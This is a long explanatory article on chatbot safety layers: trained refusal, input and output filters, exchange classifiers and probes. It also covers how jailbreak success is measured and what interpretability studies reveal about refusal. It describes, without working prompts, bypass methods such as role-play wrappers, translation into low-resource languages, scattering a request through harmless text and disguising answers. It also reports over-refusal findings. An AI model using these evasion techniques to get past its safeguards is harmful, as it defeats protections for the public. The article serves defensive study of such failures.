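# Harm filters and trained refusals in deployed chatbots, and what gets past both

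## The two layers and the gap between them

A chatbot answers typed messages using a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing. Because that writing covers subjects such as chemistry, medicine and computer security, some of what the model can produce would help a person do serious harm. Companies that offer chatbots to the public rely mainly on two defences. The first is trained refusal, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers set during training, until the model tends to decline harmful requests. The second is a filter, a classifier separate from the model's reply that can block or flag a request or an answer. Both defences sometimes fail, and how often a harmful answer reaches the user depends on how strong each one is and whether they fail on the same requests.

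### The path of a request

A request to a chatbot for how to make mustard takes the same route as a request for how to make mustard gas, a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses this pair to mark the line between allowed and forbidden content.

An input filter reads the request first, and it may read more than the latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. The filter should pass the mustard request and flag the mustard gas request, which the company can then block outright or send to a slower, more careful check.

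If the request gets through, the model reads the conversation and writes a reply. Trained refusal operates at this stage, so the model may decline altogether or answer only in part, for instance by explaining what to do after exposure to the gas but not how to make it. Developers count such a partial answer as a success, since they want to prevent the harmful content.

An output filter then reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. Some filters, called exchange classifiers, read the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Others, called activation probes, use the model's internal activations instead of the text. These are the numbers the network computes to produce each word. Many filters are guard models, which are language models that a developer has fine-tuned or instructed to label text as safe or unsafe.

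The last stage is account review, which happens after the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's flagship model, describes deeper automated review of accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and, in some cases, review by a person. OpenAI may then restrict or ban the account. This review can detect patterns that no single message shows, but it cannot withdraw an answer the user has already read.

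### How a refusal differs from a block

When the model declines the mustard gas request, the refusal comes from the same computation that would otherwise have written the recipe, and that computation uses the whole conversation. An input filter checks only the incoming text, so it has little to flag if the user words the request so indirectly that nothing in it points to a weapon. An output filter checks the answer itself, and a weapon recipe is recognisable however the user phrased the question, unless the user also gets the model to disguise the answer. Participants in a public contest that Anthropic ran in February 2025 managed to do this.

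The two defences also differ in who can change them and how fast. To alter a trained refusal, the developer has to train the model further and then check that its other behaviour has not got worse. A business that builds a product on another company's model usually cannot do this, though it can put its own filter in front of the model. Filters are easier to replace because the model stays the same. Anthropic writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, Claude generates example requests and answers from it, and the classifiers are trained on those examples. A new rule therefore requires new examples and a retrained classifier. When an outside report described a way around the filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks that one technique in over 99% of cases.

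The contrast in speed has exceptions, because a learned behaviour can change at once if the developer prepared for the change during training. For example, OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk.

Trained refusals and filter blocks also look different to the user. A trained refusal is ordinary prose in the model's usual tone, often with a reason or an alternative. A block comes from the software around the model. In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice, and by default a less capable model answers the request, labeled with its name. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and for a few kinds of request Anthropic blocks without offering a substitute model. For developers who build on Claude, *Refusals and fallback* by Anthropic describes a coded reply with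 a stop reason and usually a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", which can arrive before any output or partway through it. Anthropic warned developers in earlier documentation that such stops came with no message, so developers had to write any text the user would see.

Two things make this arrangement harder to measure from outside. When a filter stops an answer, Anthropic gives the stop reason as "refusal", so a tester who counts refusals may not know which layer acted. Also, a blocked request can often get an answer from a different model, so the count should include whether that answer is harmful.

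### The residual rate

The residual rate is the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer after every layer has acted. Recall and the false positive rate are more familiar measures, but they describe a filter alone, so neither gives the residual rate. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

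Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to a chatbot with an input filter. With the filter off, the model declines 90 and gives harmful answers to 10. The testers then run the filter by itself on the same 100 requests, and it flags 90 and misses 10. With both layers on, a harmful answer gets out only when the filter misses a request that the model would answer. That could happen for anywhere from 0 to 10 of the requests, depending on how many of the filter's misses are among the 10 that the model answers.

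If all ten are requests that the model declines anyway, nothing gets through and the residual rate is zero. If they are the very ten that the model answers, all ten get through, and the filter has added no protection whatever, in spite of its 90% recall. If the filter's misses fall at random, it will on average miss one of the ten that the model answers, which gives a residual rate of 1%. In symbols, with *a* for the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully and *r* for the filter's recall on those requests alone:

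residual rate = *a* × (1 − *r*)

In the example, *a* is 0.10, and *r* can be anywhere from 0 to 1 while overall recall stays at 90%. Published recall figures usually cover all the harmful requests in a test set. The figure that matters is *r*, which is published much less often.

The two layers can be expected to fail on some of the same requests, because a request disguised well enough to get an answer from the model may also get past the filter. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, calls a request a leak when the model answers it and the filter misses it. In tests on openly available models, every filter tested caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Karne paired these models and filters in a laboratory, and a company's complete system may do better. OpenAI, for example, trains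 refusals on dangerous biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. How well this works is an empirical question.

A filter that flags everything would reduce the residual rate to zero, but nobody would use the product. Recall therefore means little without the false positive rate. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages, or 100 false alarms. On a service with ten million harmless messages a day, the same setting would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. The first prototype of Anthropic's classifiers held up well under attack but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An updated version raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse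 some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Every developer has to make this tradeoff, and any setting that ordinary users will tolerate is likely to let some harmful requests through.

### Persona framing and claims about the user

People who want a harmful answer often change the setting of a request but keep its substance. One way to do this is persona framing, which means asking or configuring the model to answer as a character or in a role. A user can do it in a message, and a business can do it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. Most persona framing is innocent, and the people who use it include novelists, game designers, and companies that sell a chatbot with a name and a personality. But when a user puts a harmful request to the character, the model has conflicting instructions to stay in the role and to decline.

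A user's claim about their own identity is a different framing from a persona, which concerns the one who answers. Someone who claims to be a toxicologist and asks about mustard gas is giving a reason why the answer would be legitimate. That claim may be true, and companies can check it outside the chat. OpenAI runs access programmes for vetted biology organisations and verified security researchers, and Anthropic runs similar ones. Checking a persona would make no sense, since everyone involved knows the character is made up. Studies that classify both framings as role-play are therefore mixing two questions, and a model may well handle one better than the other.

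The contest mentioned above shows that personas can contribute to a bypass even in a system with filters. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a Claude model behind input and output filters. Anthropic lists role-play scenarios, often set up through system prompts, among the most successful strategies, but it gives no separate success rate for role-play, so the contest doesn't show how often it contributes.

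### Why published rates do not line up

Most of the evidence on these questions comes as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that produce an answer graded harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ranking chatbots by these rates is often meaningless, because the rates measure different things under the same name.

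The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a reported success rate. Many studies count a request as successful if any of several tries works. If a single try has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For a request that works one time in a hundred, 392 tries bring that chance to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a study that compared two attacks on the same model. The new attack scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, while an older one scored 31% with a single answer per request. In their own test, they put 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model from Meta, fifty times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. The model gave at least one answer graded harmful to 83% of the requests. An earlier study with the same requests and model, but one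 answer per request and a different grader, had reported 31%.

The choice of requests matters as much. Those 160 requests were supposed to break large AI companies' usage policies, but some were as mild as asking how an adult website's subscription model works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests on political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Answering acceptable requests raises a model's attack success rate even though the model has behaved properly. The choice of attacks can also put a particular model at a disadvantage. In OpenAI's test on a fixed set of attacks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower than Astra, but OpenAI points out that attacker programs had written those attacks to defeat its earlier models.

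Then there is the grader, which is usually another language model. If *α* is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate that a study can expect to measure is

measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two chatbots that both produce harmful answers half the time, with a grader that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still come out at 60% and 46%, because the grader's mistakes lean in different directions for the two. The problem gets worse as the true rate falls. With a true rate of 1%, a grader that recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will report nearly 6%, and most of what it reports will be error. Residual rates are often low, so this is the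 range in which they are hardest to measure.

Finally, a rate depends on whether the filters were on. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against a Claude model with and without its classifiers, and the success rate was 86% without them and 4.4% with them. Developers often publish only the rate without filters. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which use prompts written to get around refusal training, leave out the full set of production safeguards to measure the model's own robustness. Such a figure estimates *a* under attack. Calculating the residual rate also requires measuring how many of the harmful answers that get past refusal are caught by the filters.

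The evidence on how far filters and trained refusals fail on the same requests comes from studies of refusal inside models, developers' own reports, calculations about stacked defences, tests of filters on requests that models answer, and records of harmless requests that safeguards blocked. The evidence on persona framing comes from experiments in which researchers gave models a character, benchmarks run through companies' commercial services, and undercover tests by investigators posing as ordinary users.

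## How refusal is trained, and what studies of model internals show about its failures

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question is often an answer. This stage gives the model no general habit of declining requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, in a much shorter stage, and their methods have changed several times since 2022.

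### How developers train refusal

The simplest method is to train the model on examples of refusals. People write replies to sample requests, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce those replies, word by word. Most samples pair an ordinary question with a helpful answer, and some pair a harmful request with a refusal. After enough of these refusals, the model also declines harmful requests that were not in the training set. But each sample shows only one good reply and doesn't show which of two other replies would be worse, a comparison that borderline cases depend on.

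Preference training supplies it. In the method that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, the model writes several replies to one request and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give each reply a score *r*, such that

probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning: it writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If raters preferred a refusal to a recipe for mustard gas, refusing that request earns a higher score. If they also marked down refusals to explain how to make mustard, the same process discourages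 over-refusal.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and raters have to read harmful replies. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmfulness with AI feedback. In the first stage, the model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a written list of principles, and rewrites them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developer trains the reward model on those choices.

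With all of these methods, the chatbot learns from replies that follow a policy and may never have to apply the policy's text. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) changed this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model receives a request with the relevant safety rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers. A judge model, which also has the rules, keeps only the good examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on those examples with the rules removed from the request, so it has to learn the rules and recall them when they are relevant. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge scoring the answers.

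In 2025 OpenAI also changed what it rewards. A model that must either comply or refuse does badly on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, since the same question may come from a student or an attacker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which OpenAI published alongside GPT-5, moves the judgment from the request to the answer. The training reward is in essence a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

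Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A full recipe for mustard gas may be perfectly helpful to the person who asked, but its safety score of 0 makes its reward 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward, say 0.2. A partial answer covering only what to do after exposure might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety score allows, and to refuse outright when it can offer nothing safe.

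AI companies now combine these methods. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach its open gpt-oss models to refuse, according to their model card (2025). Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of chosen character traits. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution and explained that Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible replies. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training on sample replies, followed by reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. Such documents outline the methods but seldom include the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much each step contributes to a model's refusals.

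### One direction or several

Researchers need a model's activations to find out what this training changes inside it, so they mostly work with models whose weights are public. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers. The list can be thought of as a point in a space, and a direction in that space as a pattern of change across the whole list.

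Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a pattern in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (mostly weights). They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

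They took these averages at the fixed markers that a chat program inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. This gave one candidate direction for each marker and layer, and they kept the one that influenced refusal most while changing other behaviour least. When they added this direction to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, models refused requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they instead removed the direction, models refused fewer harmful requests. The result held both for models trained on sample replies and for models that had gone through preference training.

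Later work found more than one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or lack of information. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to the rest. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A single direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, but it does not represent everything the model has learned about refusing.

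### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent either harmfulness or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker before the reply.

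At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were mostly close to those for harmful requests it refused. At the last marker before the reply, they were close to those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused were grouped with the other harmless requests at the end of the request, but with the refused requests at the last marker. The activations therefore mainly reflected whether a request was harmful at the first point and whether the model would refuse it at the second.

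That is a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues added an experiment in which the two signals should produce opposite answers. They gave a model a harmless instruction and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. The right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to start a refusal. Pushing the activations along the harm direction switched the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

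Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, found that within particular categories of harm, too, judging more requests harmful does not reliably lead a model to refuse more of them. They took the part of each category's signal that the general harm signal does not cover and added it to harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the signal for hate and harassment raised the rate at which the model judged those requests harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them. The signal for illegal activity raised harm judgments by only 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1%.

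### The first words of a reply

Refusal also depends heavily on how the reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with the same models before safety training. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each token. The gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which showed that safety training had mainly changed how a reply opens. In a second test, models without safety training tended to carry on refusing when they were given the opening words of a refusal.

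Both results make sense given that a model chooses each token based on those before it, so a reply that opens with an apology or with help is likely to continue the same way. Sample refusals are also short and begin in much the same way, so training can succeed on them by changing little beyond the opening. Qi and colleagues showed that a developer can reduce this weakness by including training examples in which a reply starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. An output filter is less exposed to the weakness because it does not have to continue the answer.

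In some attacks, a model's harm signal rises only after it starts replying. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied one such attack, which presents a request as a programming task, and found that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were low just before the reply. When they trained a Llama model to tie harm to refusal at the end of the prompt, two attacks that rely on rephrasing or persuasion succeeded 8% and 1% of the time, but the programming attack still succeeded 27% of the time. Tying the two together during the reply reduced this modestly, to 22%.

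### Answering despite a harm signal, and losing the signal

When a model answers a harmful request, it may still represent the request as harmful internally, or its internal signal of harm may have weakened. The two failures look identical from the outside, but the difference matters for the second layer of defence. An activation probe could still catch the request in the first case, but a probe that relies on the weakened signal would miss it.

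The most detailed evidence that models can register harm without refusing comes from languages with little text online. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on requests translated into 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in six languages that make up less than 0.1% of a large web archive: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Qwen2.5's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6% to 28.8%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near 10% in the six languages, so the models were still responding to what users asked.

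Aziz and colleagues then computed a harm direction from only the ten widely used languages and scored requests in the other languages along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. The models' activations therefore contained information about harmfulness that often did not lead to a refusal. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored many of the missing refusals.

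But the measurements are more mixed than the title suggests. Harmful requests in the six languages also scored lower along the harm direction, so fewer of them fell in the range where the models usually refuse. Aziz and colleagues built a correction that reset the threshold for each language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and strengthened the harm signal on requests above it. Refusal of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones to 12.7%. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still did not refuse, the correction's classifier had mislabelled 94% as harmless. Of those that Qwen still did not refuse, the classifier had correctly flagged 68%, but strengthening the signal did not lead the model to refuse them. Aziz and colleagues thus rule out a complete absence of harm information as the general explanation, but lower harm scores remain part of the explanation.

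A change of wording can lower the harm reading much further. Karne found that when softer phrasing turned a refusal into an answer without changing the intent, the reading inside Gemma 4 dropped by 2.4 to 3.8 standard deviations, measured against the spread among ordinary messages. Zhao and colleagues analysed successful attacks and found that the model's activations placed some of the harmful requests among harmful ones and others among harmless ones. When an attack put the request inside a ready-made template, the reading stayed on the harmful side in every case for two Llama models, but in only 53.5% of cases for Qwen2. When an attack rewrote the request to be persuasive, the reading stayed there in 41.6%, 65% and 75% of cases, depending on the model.

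### What happens under role-play

Role-play usually leaves the request itself in plain view and changes what surrounds it, so one would expect the harm signal to survive. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They placed requests from two public test sets inside four role-play wrappers with scholarly or professional settings, and gave each harmful request a harmless partner on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the average activations for the two groups is the harm contrast. To see how much of it survived the wrapper, they calculated

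share retained = (*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

where *r* is the contrast without the wrapper, *δ* is the contrast with it, and the dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. A value near 1 means that the contrast kept its strength along the original direction, and a value near 0 means that almost none of it remained there.

Three of the models still refused some wrapped requests. In the later layers, on one of the test sets, requests whose refusal the wrapper had removed retained 0.75 to 0.80 of the harm contrast over the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers just before the reply. Requests that the models still refused retained 0.26 to 0.30 at those markers.

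Shifting the activations at those markers back towards their pattern without the wrapper restored refusal, in some settings on every request, but Chowdhury and colleagues computed that shift from the same requests they tested it on. Related shifts also raised refusal on separate requests, though one increased Gemma's refusals of harmless requests by 87.4 points. These results are evidence that this stage of the computation affects refusal, but shifting the activations would be a poor safeguard.

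For wrappers that leave the request in plain words, then, the evidence favours a model that registers the harm and answers anyway.

The finding is reasonably firm for small open models of this kind. Program-generated role-play prompts produced a similar pattern. The comparison is flawed for the Llama and Qwen models because the plain requests came with a standing instruction that the wrapped ones lacked. Gemma's format does not allow such an instruction, so its comparison did not have this flaw, and the values were nearly the same, 0.80 and 0.11. All of these figures are group averages, so they cannot be used to identify which fault caused any single answer.

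Each wrapper combines a persona with a scenario and with instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.4 points on average. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the rate by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. The findings about model internals therefore apply to the whole wrapper, and only partly to the persona.

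Two other studies complicate the account. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found that a model's activations for harmful requests in tricky narrative framings overlap with those for harmless requests in similar framings. They measured activations just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect the coming refusal, so the model may still have recognised the harm and only failed to refuse. Given one harmful and one harmless request at random, a small classifier trained on the same activations in Llama 3.1 8B still ranked the harmful one higher 98% of the time. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different route, in which successful persona-style prompts activated an internal direction for an evil character. Its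 models had already been fine-tuned towards that character, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

Users can also combine role-play with soft wording. If a role-play request only hints at its aim, the harm reading may already be low before the role-play has any effect, and the results on plainly worded requests would not apply.

### From small open models to commercial chatbots

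Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though Karne's main model has 31 billion and the largest in Arditi and colleagues' study has 72 billion. Companies rarely publish the size of their flagship models, which are probably far larger. Training also differs. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3 with its written reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI trains its reasoning models to work through a policy before they answer. That reasoning adds a lot of text after the request, and a harm signal could fade or recover before the model replies.

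The way these studies measure refusal is another obstacle. Arditi et al., Zhao et al. and Park et al. each counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as an apology. That works for models that learned to refuse in stock phrases. But a model trained on safe completions may withhold the dangerous part of an answer without using such a phrase, and a single refusal direction may not capture that behaviour.

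Even within one model, the methods support limited conclusions. A classifier that detects harm from the activations shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Pushing activations along a direction can show that the direction is able to influence the reply, but not that it normally does. Directions that look separate at one layer may also not stay separate at later ones. Park and colleagues chose category signals that didn't overlap with the general harm signal at one layer, but adding them usually strengthened that signal at later layers.

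Studies of model internals can locate where in a computation refusal breaks down and suggest whether a probe would still have a signal to detect. They cannot show how often harmful requests still get past a commercial chatbot's defenses, because that rate depends on weights that outsiders cannot inspect and on filters that these experiments left out.

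## What developers report about their filters

Anthropic has published two technical papers on the filters it built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both report attack tests, running costs and the share of ordinary traffic that the filters block. In some of the tests, Anthropic switched single layers on and off. The papers cover some of what the studies of model internals leave out, but the figures come from the company that sells the product.

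### From a written list to a filter

The first design, from 2025, starts with the list of allowed and forbidden content described earlier. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that shapes Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. It allows questions about common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Anthropic considers the list's allowed content essential for keeping wrongful blocks down.

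The training examples come from a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and another model removes any refusals. Programs make more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and a language model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless requests that it collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

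Two guard models learn from this material. The input filter learns to flag harmful requests, and also requests that try to set up a code in which the answer would make no sense without the question. The output filter has to judge an answer that the model is still writing. After each token it estimates

*p*ₜ = probability that the full answer will be harmful, given its first *t* tokens

and the software stops the answer once *p*ₜ passes a threshold. In training, every token carries the label of the whole answer, so the filter learns to anticipate where an answer is heading. A stopped answer stays stopped, which means that in use only the highest score so far matters. Anthropic therefore moves the training target gradually from the score at each token to the running maximum:

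training score at token *t* = (1 − *ω*) × *p*ₜ + *ω* × max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If Anthropic used the maximum from the start, training would correct the filter at only one token per answer and could become unstable.

The filters' thresholds determine the tradeoff between catching attacks and avoiding false positives. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

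### The attack tests of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, it invited 405 people to attack a filtered Claude model, and 183 actively took part over two months. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions, and they could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic's mean estimate of their total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

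An answer counted if it earned at least half as many checklist points as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the participants' 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and the best participant met it on six across all their reports. Some answers scored high simply because they were long, and Anthropic believes that many of those would have been far less useful than their scores suggest.

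The argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Anthropic illustrates this with a process of independent steps, each with a 60% chance of a detailed answer, which was the rate of its best participant. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an approach that works on one question often works on the next, so the steps are unlikely to be independent and the true chance is probably higher.

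One report seemed to succeed on every question. Anthropic traced this result to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output filter had flagged the answer. The rate at which attacks get past a filter therefore depends on both what the filter flags and how the code responds to a flag.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so its resistance to attack was measured on a filter that no company could have offered to customers. Anthropic then lengthened the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. With a list covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved filters refused about 1.74% of production traffic. The rise of 0.38 percentage points mentioned earlier and the fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4% both come from a narrower list covering only chemical weapons. With that list, the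 filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Wrongful blocks rose more on harmless chemistry questions than on traffic in general.

Anthropic also took a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme and ran them against four configurations. The attack success rate was about 16% for the model without refusal training and 14% for the model with it. Adding the input filter brought the rate to 2%, and adding the output filter as well brought it to 0.5%. These numbers allow an estimate of *r*, the filters' recall on requests that the model itself would answer harmfully:

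0.5% = 14% × (1 − *r*), so *r* ≈ 96%

For the machine-written attacks, the same calculation with 86% and 4.4% gives about 95%. The filters therefore caught nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's own sets that got past trained refusal. Both estimates are approximate because a model's answers vary between runs.

The sample makes trained refusal look weaker in this comparison than it is. Participants wrote these prompts to defeat a model that already had refusal training, and they probably discarded any that the model refused outright. The starting rate is also low, at 16%, because participants often changed a question's meaning to get it past the safeguards, so even an unguarded model gave an answer that missed the original point.

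Anthropic reports that 339 participants passed at least one of the eight questions in its week-long public contest in February 2025. Together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight questions, all of them in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's approach to be borderline universal. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched them on a live service. Even so, the result showed that the design could be broken.

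### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's 2026 successor to the first paper, reports that later tests found two kinds of attack that could get past separate input and output filters. One scatters the parts of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, so that the input filter finds little to flag. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, as contest participants had done, so that it looks harmless to an output filter that checks the answer without the question.

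Such attacks get less accurate answers, because the model makes more mistakes when it has to disguise what it writes. Anthropic measured this with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Anthropic, since it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

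An exchange classifier closes part of this gap. It reads the request, then checks the answer in the context of that request, in batches, as the model writes it. Anthropic needed no new training method because its ordinary input filter worked well in this role. The safeguards used 50% more compute because a larger guard model now had to read the answers too.

Anthropic ran another bounty programme to compare the two designs. The company classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Participants found 13 of these vulnerabilities against the old pair of filters and two against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

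### Cheaper checks with a cascade and a probe

To reduce the computing power needed for filtering, Anthropic put a smaller filter in front of the larger one. The small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger filter, which alone can block them. A false alarm from the small filter uses some computing time but doesn't block anything by itself, so that filter can be set to flag exchanges readily.

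Suppose the larger filter uses one unit of compute per exchange, so running it on 1,000 exchanges takes 1,000 units. The small filter uses about a third as much, so checking all 1,000 with it takes about 333 units. It passes about 10% of them to the larger filter, which adds about 100 units. Using both filters therefore takes about 433 units in total. The small filter accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Anthropic reports.

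On these numbers, the larger filter alone would use 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. The complete system cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the earlier exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer version of the larger filter and more efficient software. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, a little below the simple estimate of 2.3.

Since the first stage now made up most of the cost, the next step was to replace it with something almost free. An activation probe uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

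harm score at token *t* = (weights · activations at token *t*) + constant

Anthropic calculates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training such a probe raises a difficulty, because many harmful answers begin harmlessly. If every token carries the label of the whole answer, the probe learns to suspect innocent openings. Anthropic deals with this by averaging scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block, and by giving each position in an answer a weight that grows with its score:

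weight of position *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all positions

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. A harmless opening then hardly affects the training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily against the probe.

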